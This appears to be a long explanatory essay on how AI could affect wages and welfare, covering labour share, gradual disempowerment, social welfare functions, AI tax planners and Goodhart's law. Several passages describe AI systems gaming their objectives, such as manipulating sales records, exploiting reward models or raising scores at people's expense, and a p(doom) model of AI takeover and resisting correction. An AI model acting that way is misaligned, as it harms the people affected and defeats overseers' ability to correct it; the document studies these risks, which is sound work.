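*Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) cites official US statistics in which labour's share fell from 67.8% in 1987 to 58.4% in 2019. Output more than doubled over that period, so total pay still rose substantially. Kulveit and colleagues use a different dataset, in which the share stayed around 60% for over a century. Such series often disagree because statisticians can define labour income in several ways, for example in how they treat the self-employed.

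Neither series is strong evidence about AI's effects. The fall from 1987 to 2019 came before the current generation of systems, and *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) cites the economist Matthew Rognlie's finding that much of the measured rise in capital's share came from housing and markups (the gap between prices and costs) rather than productive machinery. The paper calls the recent evidence mixed on whether jobs lost to AI show up in economy-wide data yet. An economy-wide figure can stay flat while one group of workers loses badly, so the mixed evidence doesn't rule out such losses.

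There is also a theoretical reason not to treat a falling labour share as a falling wage. *Resolving the automation paradox* proves that in a competitive economy with constant returns to scale, some labour share maximises wages, and that this share depends only on how much capital there is per worker. If the actual share is higher, more automation raises the average wage. We can see the pattern in a textbook production function, where k is capital per worker, α is capital's share of income and the wage is

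w = (1 − α) kᵅ

Suppose that automation raises α while k stays at 20. The wage rises from 1.99 when labour's share is 60% to 2.46 when it is a third, then falls to 2.20 at 20% and 1.48 at 10%. Kulveit and colleagues expect a similar path, with wages growing for a while and collapsing before automation is complete. *Resolving the automation paradox* estimates that average wages are still in the rising phase, so growing pay over the next few years would not settle which of them is right about where wages end up.

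Average wages can also rise while the poorest workers lose. *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026) models an economy where households differ in skill and wealth. In a scenario where automation greatly raises productivity, total consumption is 18% higher than without automation, and total wages are also higher. But households with low skills and little wealth consume less, because automation threatens their wages and they own almost nothing that gains in value.

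### Defining AI by economically valuable work

Some developers define their goal in terms of the labour market. OpenAI's 2018 Charter defines artificial general intelligence as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Such a system could replace most paid labour if it were cheap enough, so the definition roughly marks the point at which wages might stop linking output to welfare. The Charter separately commits OpenAI to making such systems benefit all of humanity, but a system could meet the definition without doing so.

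OpenAI has also built a test of progress towards economically useful AI, *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). It covers the mostly digital occupations with the highest total pay in each of the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. Workers in these 44 occupations together earn about $3 trillion a year. Experienced professionals wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, and a typical task takes an expert seven hours. For 220 of the tasks, other professionals compared the AI's work with a human expert's, usually without knowing which was which. Claude Opus 4.1, the best model in the 2025 tests, matched or beat the expert 47.6% of the time.

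Patwardhan and colleagues estimated the value of each task by multiplying the hours it takes by the occupation's median hourly wage. A seven-hour task at $50 an hour is worth $350, whether it helps patients get appointments sooner or makes a subscription harder to cancel. If AI halved an occupation's median wage, the same tasks would be worth half as much on this measure, even if people benefited just as much from the results.

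The benchmark leaves out manual work and tasks that require people to talk to each other. It also leaves out unpaid care, such as a daughter looking after her father at home, because it uses wages to calculate the value of work. These omissions are reasonable for a benchmark meant to show what AI could do in the labour market before firms have widely adopted it. A high score is evidence that AI can do work that employers now pay people to do. To judge whether people would be better off, we would also need to know what the work was for and where the displaced workers' income would come from.

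### When firms and governments need people less

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two ways people keep an economy or a state working in their interests. One is deliberate action, such as voting, striking or boycotting a company. The other works without anyone intending it, because firms and governments need human labour and cooperation. The second is easy to overlook because nobody has lived in a society without it.

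They argue that a firm that has people check every decision will lose business to one that lets AI systems decide faster and more cheaply, and that investors will move their money to firms that rely on AI. Once people expect AI to take over a profession, they have less reason to spend years training for it, which makes the firms in that field depend on AI even more.

As wages shrink, households account for a smaller share of spending, and firms turn to customers with more money, which may be other automated firms that want computing power. Statisticians count a new data centre as investment, so this kind of spending can keep GDP growing. Output could be at a record high under either of two outcomes that Kulveit and colleagues describe. In relative disempowerment, people remain well off, and perhaps get richer, but direct less and less of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle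 to meet basic needs because automated businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, though entertainment might still be nearly free.

A state that relies on taxes from AI companies would also have less need for a skilled and cooperative population. Kulveit and colleagues compare it to rentier states, which get their income from oil or similar sources and tend to be less accountable to their citizens. Automating the police and military would remove another check on rulers, because human officers and soldiers can refuse orders.

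The government could tax the owners and pay everyone else, as in the last row of the table, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that this would make people more dependent on the state. The workers in that row get half their income from the state, so it has power over them even as it needs them less. Owning capital would reduce that dependence, but the paper cites Beren Millidge's observation that English landowners, who started from a strong position, still lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution. This is a better argument about power than about welfare, since a family can lose influence and still live comfortably.

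A second reply is that people would keep the vote. Pensioners earn no wages, but many democracies treat them generously because they turn out at elections. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and remains one. These cases show that institutions can protect people whose labour the state does not need. But retired people live among relatives and neighbours who work, and Norway still taxes wages, so neither case closely resembles a country where hardly anybody has a job.

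*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual accounts of this kind, including Kulveit and colleagues', for assuming that AI progress continues without interruption while people lose their power. That assumption may be wrong, because mass unemployment could bring down governments or provoke strict limits on AI long before people became powerless. Such limits would, however, have to survive competition from countries without them.

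*Gradual Disempowerment* is strongest as an account of incentives. It does not estimate how likely disempowerment is or how fast it would happen. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of GDP separately from those of labour and capital, taxing AI revenue, and requiring human oversight of critical decisions. They also admit that nobody has a plausible plan for stopping disempowerment altogether.

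### Aiming for enough

O'Neill and colleagues propose changing the purpose of the economy. They argue that AI developed in an economy devoted to endless growth is likely to pursue growth too, and that a superintelligent system might treat people as resources to use up. They call this the economic alignment problem. But it is a large step to infer an AI's goals from those of the company that builds it, because a company can seek profit and still train its chatbot on people's ratings of its answers, without ever giving it profit or GDP as an objective. Edelman and colleagues make a more modest claim that is easier to defend, which is that a system can do exactly what its operator intends and still lead to bad outcomes if the operator's goals conflict with other people's.

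O'Neill and colleagues propose to replace maximising with satisficing. By this they mean not pursuing any single objective to an extreme, and meeting several thresholds at once when success on one cannot make up for failure on another. They take their thresholds from the economist Kate Raworth's "Doughnut", a diagram in which a good economy stays between an inner ring of social needs, such as health and education, and an outer ring of environmental limits.

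The city could combine the forty-minute clinic rule with a minimum level of output and a cap on emissions. But many timetables might meet all three conditions, or none might. O'Neill and colleagues deny that satisficing means accepting any option that passes, but they do not give a rule for choosing among the options that pass. The trips to the park would also be protected only if someone had thought to set a threshold for them.

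They argue against growth partly on the grounds that extra income does little for well-being once people's needs are met. The 2023 happiness study by Kahneman, Killingsworth and Mellers is evidence against a strong version of this claim, but not against the weaker claim that a given sum does much less for the rich than for the poor.

O'Neill and colleagues also give a reason that redistribution might not be enough. They compared how satisfying and meaningful people find 417 occupations with how exposed each one is to automation. With exposure estimates from 2013, the most exposed jobs tended to be less satisfying. With estimates from 2023, this relationship weakens or reverses, and the exposed occupations include teachers and therapists. People in exposed occupations may keep their jobs, and a therapist may use AI only for her notes. But if she lost her practice, a payment equal to her old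 salary would not replace what the work meant to her. For this reason, O'Neill and colleagues favour a guarantee of socially useful jobs over a universal basic income.

### What faster growth is worth

Slower growth also harms people, and they can be hard to identify. For example, someone may die of a disease that faster research would have cured. In the model with low-skill households, a tax high enough to stop automation protects those households' wages but reduces total consumption by about 15%.

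In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) weigh fast growth against the risk of human extinction. They consider AI that does every economically valuable task better than people. They assume that growth stays near its historical 1.75% a year as long as people make the important decisions, because slow human decisions hold production back. If AI takes over those decisions, growth could reach 20–30% a year, the rate at which computing power has historically accumulated. After ten years at 30%, consumption would be about 20 times today's level, compared with 1.2 times at 1.75%.

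Only human consumption counts as welfare in their model. An AI system with the wrong goals could expand output just as fast by making things that no person uses, and leave nothing for people to live on. They write the probability of disaster as

p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

where p₁ is the chance that such AI arrives, p₂ the chance that it then takes over, and p₃ the chance that its goals conflict with human flourishing from the start. The last term covers a system whose goals begin well, go wrong later and resist correction, which has probability p₄.

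To compare the futures, they add up utility over time:

W(g) = ∫₀^∞ e^(−ρt) u(c₀e^(gt)) dt

Here g is the growth rate, c₀ is consumption today and ρ is the discount rate on future utility. If AI brings 30% growth but also a probability p of immediate extinction, developing it is worthwhile when (1 − p)·W(0.30) exceeds W(0.0175).

The highest acceptable risk of extinction depends mostly on the shape of the utility function u. If utility is the log of consumption, it can rise without limit, and with ρ at 3% a year the gamble is acceptable up to a 45% chance of extinction. Growiec and Prettner consider greater risk aversion more realistic and use u = 1 − 1/c, which never exceeds 1 however rich people become. The highest acceptable risk is then about 1 in 100,000. Even with log utility, it would be worth giving up 87.5% of consumption every year to remove a 10% chance of immediate extinction.

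The 1 in 100,000 also depends, less visibly, on how far above subsistence the model assumes people live today. In the model, utility is zero at a consumption of 1, which Growiec and Prettner interpret as bare subsistence. Their published results fit a starting consumption of about 47,000, or 47,000 times subsistence. At that level a person already has 99.998% of all the utility that the formula allows, so growth can add almost nothing. If we start at 50 times subsistence instead, the same formula gives an acceptable risk of about 1%. That is nearly a thousand times higher, but still well below the 10% or higher chance of extinction that several AI company leaders have suggested. The corrected model still supports caution, but it gives much weaker support to the claim that AI would have to be almost perfectly safe.

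The numerical comparison also leaves out a middle course that Growiec and Prettner describe, in which people keep control and growth rises more modestly. And it treats humanity as one representative consumer, who would be twice as rich in the economy where output doubled and wages fell by a third.

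## Using welfare itself as the objective

If output and surplus leave out so much, a designer could give an AI system welfare itself as its objective. Researchers have built small systems of this kind since 2020. Each needs a social welfare function to rank outcomes, and people who agree on the facts can still disagree about which function to use.

### Four ways to rank outcomes

Write uᵢ for the welfare of person i. The simplest function adds everyone's welfare together:

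W = Σ uᵢ

A gain then counts the same whoever gets it. Prioritarians, philosophers who think a gain matters more when it goes to someone badly off, first put each person's welfare through a function g that rises more and more slowly:

W = Σ g(uᵢ)

Economists often apply the same idea to incomes, which they can measure. In 1970 Anthony Atkinson proposed a family of functions with one adjustable number, ε, which economists call inequality aversion:

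W = (1/n) Σ xᵢ^(1−ε) / (1 − ε)

Here xᵢ is person i's income and n is the number of people. At ε = 1 the formula would divide by zero, so the average of ln xᵢ replaces it. At ε = 0 the function is average income. As ε rises, the poorest people count for more, and in the limit the function becomes maximin, which ranks outcomes by how well the worst-off person does.

Suppose a policy could give two people any of three pairs of incomes.

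| Option | Incomes | Sum | Sum of logs | Lowest income |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 100 and 10 | **110** | 6.91 | 10 |
| B | 80 and 20 | 100 | **7.38** | 20 |
| C | 45 and 25 | 70 | 7.03 | **25** |

A is best by the sum, B by the sum of logs, and C by maximin. Within Atkinson's family, A is best if ε is below about 0.38, B between there and about 1.97, and C above that. An extra euro counts 2.4 times as much for a person with an income of 10 as for a person with an income of 100 at ε = 0.38, and about 93 times as much at ε = 1.97. The UK Treasury has used ε = 1.3 to weight gains by income. At that value, the ratio is about 20 and B is best.

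Two people can choose the same ε for different reasons. One may believe that extra money adds less to a rich person's welfare, which is partly a factual claim. The other may believe that a rich person's welfare matters less, which is a moral claim.

### Why rankings are not enough

Welfare, unlike income, has no common unit. Lionel Robbins argued in the 1930s that no observation could show whether one person's satisfaction was greater than another's. Many economists afterwards tried to work only with each person's ranking of the options.

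In 1951 Kenneth Arrow showed that individual rankings alone don't provide enough information for a satisfactory social ranking. He proved that no rule can turn every possible set of individual rankings of three or more options into a consistent social ranking while meeting three conditions. If everyone prefers one option to another, the social ranking must agree. How society ranks two options must depend only on how people rank those two, and no single person's ranking may always win.

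Majority voting fails because majority preferences can form a cycle. Suppose a city can afford only one of three buses. One resident ranks them estate, airport, night, another ranks them airport, night, estate, and a third ranks them night, estate, airport. Two of the three prefer the estate bus to the airport bus, two prefer the airport bus to the night bus, and two prefer the night bus to the estate bus, so a majority would prefer a different bus whichever one the city runs.

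Amartya Sen showed that the conditions no longer conflict if the rule can use comparisons of welfare between people. The comparisons needed depend on the welfare function. To maximise total welfare, a planner must know whether the pensioner loses more from a closure than the traveller gains. Under maximin, the planner only has to know who is worse off, which is often easier to judge. The conflict can also be avoided without comparing welfare if preferences are orderly. For example, majority voting produces a winner when residents are choosing a tax rate and each likes a rate less the further it is from their favourite.

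### People who expect little

Comparable information usually has to come from asking people about their lives, and their answers depend on what they have come to expect. Sen discussed a 1944 survey near Calcutta, taken the year after the Bengal famine, in which 48.5% of widowers but only 2.5% of widows described their health as ill or indifferent, even though widows were an especially deprived group. Martha Nussbaum met malnourished women in Andhra Pradesh whose village had no reliable clean water. By her account, they had felt no anger about this until a government programme encouraged them to see it as something that could change.

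People who are deprived sometimes come to want less, and philosophers call the resulting preferences adaptive. An AI system told to maximise satisfaction would hardly register these people's deprivation as a problem, because they are easily satisfied. The system could also raise its score by persuading people to want less, which may cost less than providing a service such as a bus.

Sen and Nussbaum would instead look at capabilities, meaning what a person is really able to do and be, such as staying healthy or moving about freely. Like an objective list theory, this approach counts a pensioner's inability to go to the park as a loss even if the pensioner has stopped wanting to go. It can also be criticized as elitist in the same way, because someone has to write the list of capabilities.

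### The WELLBY

The UK Treasury lets officials use reported life satisfaction when deciding what to fund. Its 2021 guidance uses the well-being-adjusted life year (WELLBY), which is a one-point change in one person's life satisfaction, on a scale from 0 to 10, for one year. The guidance gives a WELLBY a standard value of £13,000 in 2019 prices, with a range from £10,000 to £16,000.

Suppose the closed bus route had 300 regular passengers, and losing it lowers each passenger's life satisfaction by 0.2 points for a year. That is a loss of 60 WELLBYs, worth £780,000. If each passenger made 100 trips a year and would have paid at most €1 a trip, the lost consumer surplus would be at most €30,000. The WELLBY gives these passengers much more weight because it counts a point of satisfaction equally for rich and poor. The 0.2 is invented, and to estimate the real figure the city would need to compare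 the passengers carefully with similar residents.

Adding up points assumes that everyone uses the scale the same way. One person may use all of it, while another never answers below 5 or above 8. A loss that lowers the first person's score by five points might lower the second's by only one and a half, so a system that maximised WELLBYs would give priority to protecting the first person. Researchers can check for this by asking everyone to rate the same short descriptions of fictional lives. If a respondent rates all of them between 5 and 8, her answers about her own life probably need rescaling. This works only if people judge the fictional lives by the same standards as their own. Differences in how people use the scale may average out in a large national survey, but they matter more when the people who lose and those who gain belong to different generations or cultures.

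The WELLBY also values a rise from 2 to 3 the same as a rise from 8 to 9, so it gives no priority to the worse off unless somebody adds weights. An agency that ran its own survey could inflate the result by asking people just after giving them something, or by losing contact with the least satisfied.

### Salesforce's tax planner

Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021), at the software company Salesforce, were among the first to train an AI system on a social welfare function. *The AI Economist* describes their small simulated economy, in which agents gather wood and stone, trade them, and build houses for coins. Some agents earn three times as much per house as others. An AI planner sets seven income tax rates at the start of each simulated year, and the agents share the revenue equally. Reinforcement learning trains the agents to increase their own utility, which rises with coins and falls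 with work, and the planner to increase welfare. To keep the training stable, the researchers first let the agents adapt to many different, partly random taxes.

In one version, welfare was equality times productivity:

equality = 1 − [N / (N − 1)] × Gini

productivity = Σ Cᵢ

where Cᵢ is agent i's coins, N is the number of agents, and the Gini coefficient is a standard measure of inequality, with zero meaning that everyone has the same. This looks like an even-handed balance, but multiplying it out gives a sum of coins weighted by rank. With four agents, the poorest agent's coins have a weight of 2, the next agent's 4/3, the next 2/3, and the richest agent's zero. A further coin for the richest agent raises productivity and lowers equality by amounts that exactly cancel.

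With two people, the product is twice the lower income, so C scores highest in the table above. Without the factor N/(N − 1), which makes equality range from 0 to 1, B scores highest instead. The factor hardly matters in a large population, but with four agents it does, and it could change which policy is best.

The learned taxes beat those from a well-known formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez, which assumes that each person makes a single decision about how much to work. With four agents, equality times productivity was 12% higher than under the Saez taxes. When the objective was instead a sum of utilities that gave more weight to poorer agents, the gain was 8%. With ten agents, the gains were 8.6% and 2%. *The AI Economist* (2020), an earlier version, reported 47% more equality and 11% less productivity than in an economy without taxes.

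In the four-agent economy, the planner favoured an odd tax schedule, with the highest rates on incomes of 39 to 160 coins and the lowest on the brackets just below and above. High earners learned to bunch their income into certain years so that more of it fell in a low-tax bracket. The planner still scored best despite this gaming.

Zheng and colleagues did not think the results were ready for real policy. The agents were few and perfectly rational, and they had no health or families to look after. Equality times productivity also leaves out how hard the agents work, so a planner could raise it by exhausting them. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that the ranking of tax systems depends on the welfare function and on the assumption that agents cannot respond in ways outside the model, such as moving abroad. The ranking did change with the welfare function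 in the experiments, where the Saez taxes always beat a US-style schedule on the weighted sum of utilities but often lost to it on equality times productivity.

### Letting people vote

Koster, Balaguer and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) avoided choosing a welfare function by training a system to win votes. In *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI*, groups of four people played an investment game for real money. One player received 10 coins a round, and the other three each received the same amount, between 2 and 10. Each player decided how many coins to put in a common fund, which grew by 60% before a referee shared it out.

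The table shows how three traditional rules would divide the fund if the richer player puts in 5 of 10 coins and each of the others puts in both of their 2 coins. The total to share is 17.6.

| Rule | Richer player gets | Each other player gets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Equal shares ("strict egalitarian") | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| In proportion to coins put in ("libertarian") | 8.0 | 3.2 |
| In proportion to the fraction of one's coins put in ("liberal egalitarian") | 2.5 | 5.0 |

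Each rule has a practical weakness. Equal shares encourage people to keep their coins and benefit from what others contribute, the libertarian rule leaves the initial inequality in place, and the liberal egalitarian rule gives the richer player little reason to contribute.

The researchers trained neural networks to imitate how people had played and voted, then trained the AI referee to win the votes of these simulated players. Its rule resembled the liberal egalitarian one, except that players who put in less than about half of their coins got almost nothing back. New groups of people then played ten rounds under the AI's rule and ten under a rival rule, and voted on which to play again. The AI's rule won 66.2% of votes against equal shares, 60.8% against the libertarian rule and 54.5% against the liberal egalitarian one. It also won 63.3% against human referees who had trained for about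 an hour and were paid for each vote they won. But in the most unequal games, it did no better than the liberal egalitarian rule.

This method can produce a winner despite Arrow's theorem because people vote on only two rules at a time. With many rules, majority preferences could again form a cycle, though in simulated votes among a family of traditional rules, the liberal egalitarian rule was competitive with every other. Voting also doesn't require comparing welfare between people, but it therefore ignores how much each person cares. For example, three players who would each gain one coin can outvote a player who would lose ten.

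Koster and colleagues acknowledge this danger of majority tyranny, and one of their experiments gives some reassurance. They trained a second referee on simulated players who maximised their own returns. When incomes were unequal, it paid mostly the three poorer players and neglected the richer one, who soon stopped contributing, which left everyone worse off. People preferred the original AI rule to this one by 57.2% to 42.8%. But the majority in this game needed the rich player's coins, while the bus passengers are a minority with little to withhold, so nothing similar would protect them if the city voted for the airport line. Koster and colleagues present their method as a way to design policies and say explicitly that it is not an argument for "AI government".

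### Simulated citizens

Later researchers have mostly replaced the simple agents with language models. In *LLM Economist*, Karten, Li and colleagues (2025) simulated 100 workers with incomes and occupations drawn from US census data. A language model played each worker and decided how many hours to work, and another, the planner, set the taxes. The planner reached about 90% of the highest achievable welfare, provided each tax year was long enough for the workers to adjust.

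The planner's objective was Σ uᵢ/zᵢ, where uᵢ is worker i's utility and zᵢ is their income before tax. Dividing by income is meant to favour the poor, but the planner's taxes also affect how much people earn. A worker with an income of 10 and a utility of 5 adds 0.5 to the score. If higher taxes make her work less, so that her income falls to 5 and her utility to 4, she adds 0.8. Measured welfare rises even though she is worse off. The distribution of pre-tax income stayed stable in the experiments, so this planner does not seem to have raised its score this way, but a stronger optimiser might.

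In some runs the workers also had political opinions. One was a 32-year-old entrepreneur who saw higher taxes as a punishment for success. Workers lost utility if they were dissatisfied with the tax schedule, and Karten and colleagues set the penalty so that taxes one bracket away from what a worker wanted would halve that worker's utility. Whoever writes these characters therefore decides part of what counts as welfare.

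*Social World Model-Augmented Mechanism Design Policy Learning* (2025) still uses the older objective, equality times productivity, with four simulated agents. *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar product to test how 20 language models divide work among 12 smaller models. Fairness is 1 minus the Gini coefficient of tasks per recipient, and efficiency is correct answers divided by cost. Welfare here therefore means being given tasks, whether or not the recipient would want them.

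Shi and colleagues multiplied the efficiency and fairness scores so that a very unequal allocation could not do well. But a large enough gain in efficiency can still make up for low fairness. A simple rule that gave tasks only to the most efficient recipients scored 31.2 with a fairness of 0.25, while the best language model scored 30.1 with a fairness of 0.59. Random allocation scored higher than 15 of the 20 models, and a rule that always chose whoever had received the fewest tasks scored 36.5, higher than all of them. The models' choices were also easy to sway, and threats or temptations in the prompt could make them allocate tasks more evenly but somewhat less efficiently.

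### GDP with inequality built in

Governments could apply the same arithmetic to whole countries. Kandasamy (2026), in *GAGI*, proposes a Gini-adjusted index that regulators could compute every year to see whether automation is making people better off:

GAGI = [(1 − G) × y / π] now ÷ [(1 − G) × y / π] in 2010

Here G is the Gini coefficient, y is GDP per head adjusted for inflation, and π is the consumer price index. A value above 1 is supposed to mean that prosperity has improved since 2010. The inequality adjustment has a sensible interpretation, since average income times (1 − G) is the expected income of the poorer of two people picked at random from a large population. All the inputs are public, so outsiders can check the result.

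The π term is a problem because GDP per head in constant dollars already has inflation taken out, and dividing by consumer prices takes it out again. Kandasamy defends this by arguing that GDP prices and consumer prices cover different baskets of goods. That would justify correcting for the difference between the two price indices, but the formula deducts the whole rise in consumer prices. If output per head and inequality never changed and prices rose by 2% a year, the index would fall within nine years to below 0.85, which Kandasamy gives as an example of a level at which governments should worry.

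Kandasamy expects the price adjustment to matter much less than inequality, but has not tested this, and the paper's figures suggest the opposite. The rise in the US Gini coefficient from 40.0 to 41.8 since 2010 lowers the index by 3%, while the rise in US consumer prices since January 2019 lowers it by about 20%. The paper reports that the gap between GAGI and GDP widened in every G7 country after 2022, as AI investment accelerated. A burst of inflation would produce the same pattern even without AI.

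The error is easy to fix by adjusting for consumer prices once. The corrected index would be a reasonable measure of shared income, though it would still have GDP's other omissions. Its weights come from the Gini formula and depend only on a person's income rank, so a government that wanted different weights would need another index. The warning threshold is explicitly left to governments, which could postpone a warning by setting it lower or by using income data that leave out the very rich.

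### Flourishing in six parts

Ruan, Teubner and Bremen (2026), in *Optimising for Flourishing*, want a broader measure. They divide flourishing into physical, emotional, financial, relational, spiritual and planetary well-being, and combine survey answers with records such as sickness absence and air quality. A weighted sum of the six gives a total F. Their "Return on Flourishing" is the change in F divided by what an intervention costs, and they suggest that AI systems could pursue

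R = αΠ + βF

where Π is profit or another conventional target. As AI makes goods abundant, β would approach 1 and flourishing would become the main objective. But β alone cannot do that. If Π is in euros and F runs from 0 to 10, a system with α and β both equal to 1 will give up all of F for €11. The result depends on the units and on α, which the proposal leaves open.

Return on spending is also a poor objective. A scheme that adds 10 units of flourishing for €1,000 has twice the return of one that adds 5,000 units for €1 million, so a system judged on the ratio would choose the smaller scheme.

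The safeguards are the best part of the proposal. Ruan and colleagues would approve an AI deployment only if no important dimension of welfare falls below an agreed minimum, no affected group suffers an unacceptable loss, the result holds up under other weights and measures, and the deployment does at least as well as the feasible alternatives. In their example, a company uses AI to change 2,000 jobs and gets 15% more output and 12% fewer errors, but its workers lose autonomy, security and meaning in their work. A total could hide those losses, but under the safeguards the company has to redesign the system, for instance by guaranteeing retraining and keeping some decisions with its staff.

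Ruan and colleagues want the people affected to help set the weights and minimums, so that the company does not decide them alone. The company could still influence the scores in many ways. Workers may give cheerful answers if they doubt that a survey is confidential. Sickness absence can fall because people are healthier or because they are afraid to stay at home, and the divorce rate can fall because marriages are happier or because bad ones are harder to leave. Ruan and colleagues warn about some of these ambiguities. They have not yet tested the framework in a trial, and they do not claim that it is ready to serve as an AI system's reward.

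### Asking for reasons

All these measures treat welfare as something we can measure on a scale. Edelman and colleagues think this loses too much. A ranking does not show why someone prefers one thing to another, and a plain written instruction such as "be helpful" does not specify what counts as helping. If a student asks for the answers to a take-home exam, a system told to be helpful might supply them, refuse, or explain the ideas so the student can work out the answers.

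"Thick" models of value restrict what can count as a value without deciding which values are right. One method, Moral Graph Elicitation, uses a language model to interview people about a difficult case, such as what a chatbot should say to a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. The model asks what a good answer would pay attention to, rather than recording whether someone is "pro-life" or "pro-choice". People with opposite politics may both want the answer to be kind and to take her faith seriously. The method counts something as a value only if people use it to make choices and do not want it merely as a means to something else, which rules out getting rich but might include friendship.

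For the bus route, such an interview could establish that a pensioner values the park because she sees her friends there. The city might then find another way for them to meet, an option it would not discover by measuring her willingness to pay for a bus. But if the budget can cover only a way for her to see her friends or a shorter journey for someone else, the interview does not settle which to choose. This approach needs no numerical weights, but its designers still decide what counts as a value. Edelman and colleagues warn that when people talk to an AI system at length, it becomes hard to tell their own views from suggestions they have merely accepted. This could also happen in these interviews, which a language model conducts. The paper describes thick models as still mostly theoretical, with few working examples.

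### One number or several

A single number lets a system rank thousands of timetables, and it makes the trade-offs explicit enough to criticise. For example, anyone can multiply out equality times productivity and see that it gives the richest agent no weight. But a good total can hide a disaster for a few people.

A dashboard like the UN's shows such losses, but without weights it brings back Arrow's problem. If each indicator only ranks the timetables, and nobody will say how much of one indicator is worth how much of another, combining the indicators poses the same problem as combining voters' rankings.

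People often don't need to agree on exact weights, because one choice may be best under all the weights they find reasonable. In the example at the start, everyone whose ε lies between 0.4 and 1.9 can agree on B. An AI system could report the range of weights for which its choice is best, and leave the decision to elected officials when the best choice changes within the range that people dispute. It could also treat minimums like those of Ruan and colleagues as constraints, alongside the forty-minute clinic rule.

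The city council could decide whether to close a route in this way, considering both the lost WELLBYs and the extra output. But a system that reassigns buses every few minutes acts too often for the council to decide each case, so someone has to write the weights and minimums in advance, including for situations that nobody has thought of.

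## What strong optimisation does to an imperfect measure

People who set a system's weights and minimums in advance rely on a measure that has tracked welfare in the cases they know about, but a capable system may find other cases in which the measure no longer tracks welfare. Economists call this problem Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, who was writing about British monetary policy. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of AI agents, quotes his 1975 observation that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

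### Four ways for a measure to fail

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates the law into four mechanisms: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. All four could affect the city that runs its buses to maximise output.

Regressional Goodhart comes from ordinary error. Suppose the city forecasts the extra output from many timetables and picks the one with the highest forecast. That timetable is probably good, but its forecast is probably too high. If true gains and forecast errors follow bell curves of the same width centred on zero, a timetable with a forecast gain of €2 million will deliver €1 million on average. The city gains less than forecast, but it has still made the best choice it could. *Embedded Agency* gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone, and describes this variant as the easiest to deal with, because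 a planner who knows how large the errors are can discount the forecast.

In extremal Goodhart, the measure tracks welfare within the observed range but not beyond it. People who work forty hours a week may be better off than people who can find only ten, because they earn more. A system that raises output by scheduling eighty-hour weeks has left the range in which longer hours went with greater welfare. Such failures are harder to anticipate than regressional ones, because the relationship between the measure and welfare can change abruptly.

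Causal Goodhart occurs when the measure and the goal rise together without the measure causing the goal. Prosperous districts may have more card payments, so a city might use card payments to measure trade. If an AI system gets shops to refuse cash, card payments rise without any increase in trade. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of AI systems trained against a learned reward, gives a similar example. Informative answers tend to be longer, so a reward model may learn to favour length, and a system trained on it will write longer answers that are no better.

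Adversarial Goodhart occurs when someone deliberately manipulates the measure. If a hotel chain learns that buses go where takings are highest, it can book all its sales through its airport branch. The AI system can also manipulate the measure, for example by altering the sales records itself. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* left this case out because the models it studied were too weak for such strategies, and warned that its results might not hold for stronger models.

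Manheim and Garrabrant add that all these effects matter more when more optimisation power goes into raising the measure. For example, suppose the city's measure is accurate to within a point or so for nearly every timetable, but one timetable in 10,000 exploits a flaw in the accounts that inflates its score by up to 1,000 points. A clerk who compares ten timetables has about one chance in 1,000 of finding one that does. A program that compares a million will find about a hundred, and will choose one with an enormous error.

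If the size of the error is unrelated to how well a timetable serves passengers, the program's choice is about as good for them as a timetable picked at random. If the largest errors tend to occur in timetables that serve passengers badly, the choice is worse than random. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call Goodhart's law weak when over-optimising the measure is useless for the true goal and strong when it is harmful. They prove that the outcome depends on how often very large gaps occur between the measure and the goal, which is called the tail of the gap's distribution.

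### An objective that leaves something out

Even a measure with no errors at all can do harm if it covers only part of what people value. Let x be the bus service between the airport and the business district, which shows up in the city's output, and let y be the service to the outlying estates, which does not. Welfare is

W = ln x + ln y

so each kind of service matters less the more of it there already is. The city can run at most 10 units of service in total, so x + y ≤ 10. It starts with 2 of each and tells the system to raise x.

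| x (in the objective) | y (not in the objective) | Welfare |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 2 | 1.39 |
| 5 | 2 | 2.30 |
| 8 | 2 | 2.77 |
| 9 | 1 | 2.20 |
| 9.6 | 0.4 | 1.35 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | −0.01 |

Until x reaches 8, the system uses spare capacity, and the score and welfare rise together. An official who reviewed the system at this stage would conclude that the objective worked very well. Beyond that point, each further unit of x has to come out of y. At (8, 2), a small increase in x adds about an eighth of its size to welfare, while the matching cut in y subtracts about half of its size. From there to (9.9, 0.1), the score rises by another 24%, and welfare falls below its starting level. Welfare would be highest, at 3.22, with 5 of each, but nothing in the objective directs the system to that outcome.

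Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove a general version of this result in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, people value L attributes of the world, but the objective includes only J < L of them. More of any attribute is always better, but a resource constraint C(s) ≤ 0 limits which states s of the world are possible. The system keeps changing the world until its score is as high as the constraint allows.

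Their first theorem is that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute missing from the objective ends at its minimum. If y were above its minimum, the system could convert a little of it into x and score higher. This need not lower welfare. If welfare were x + y, moving service from one group to the other would leave the total unchanged.

By their main theorem, the system will eventually push welfare to any given level u or below, however low u is, if two conditions hold. First, the set of states that are both possible and at least as good as u must be compact, which roughly means that changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than u. Second, at least one attribute missing from the objective must be able to fall far enough. Diminishing returns of the kind in the bus example, along with some technical assumptions, are enough for compactness.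 The theorem then holds for every incomplete objective that rises with the attributes it includes, so choosing different attributes does not avoid the problem.

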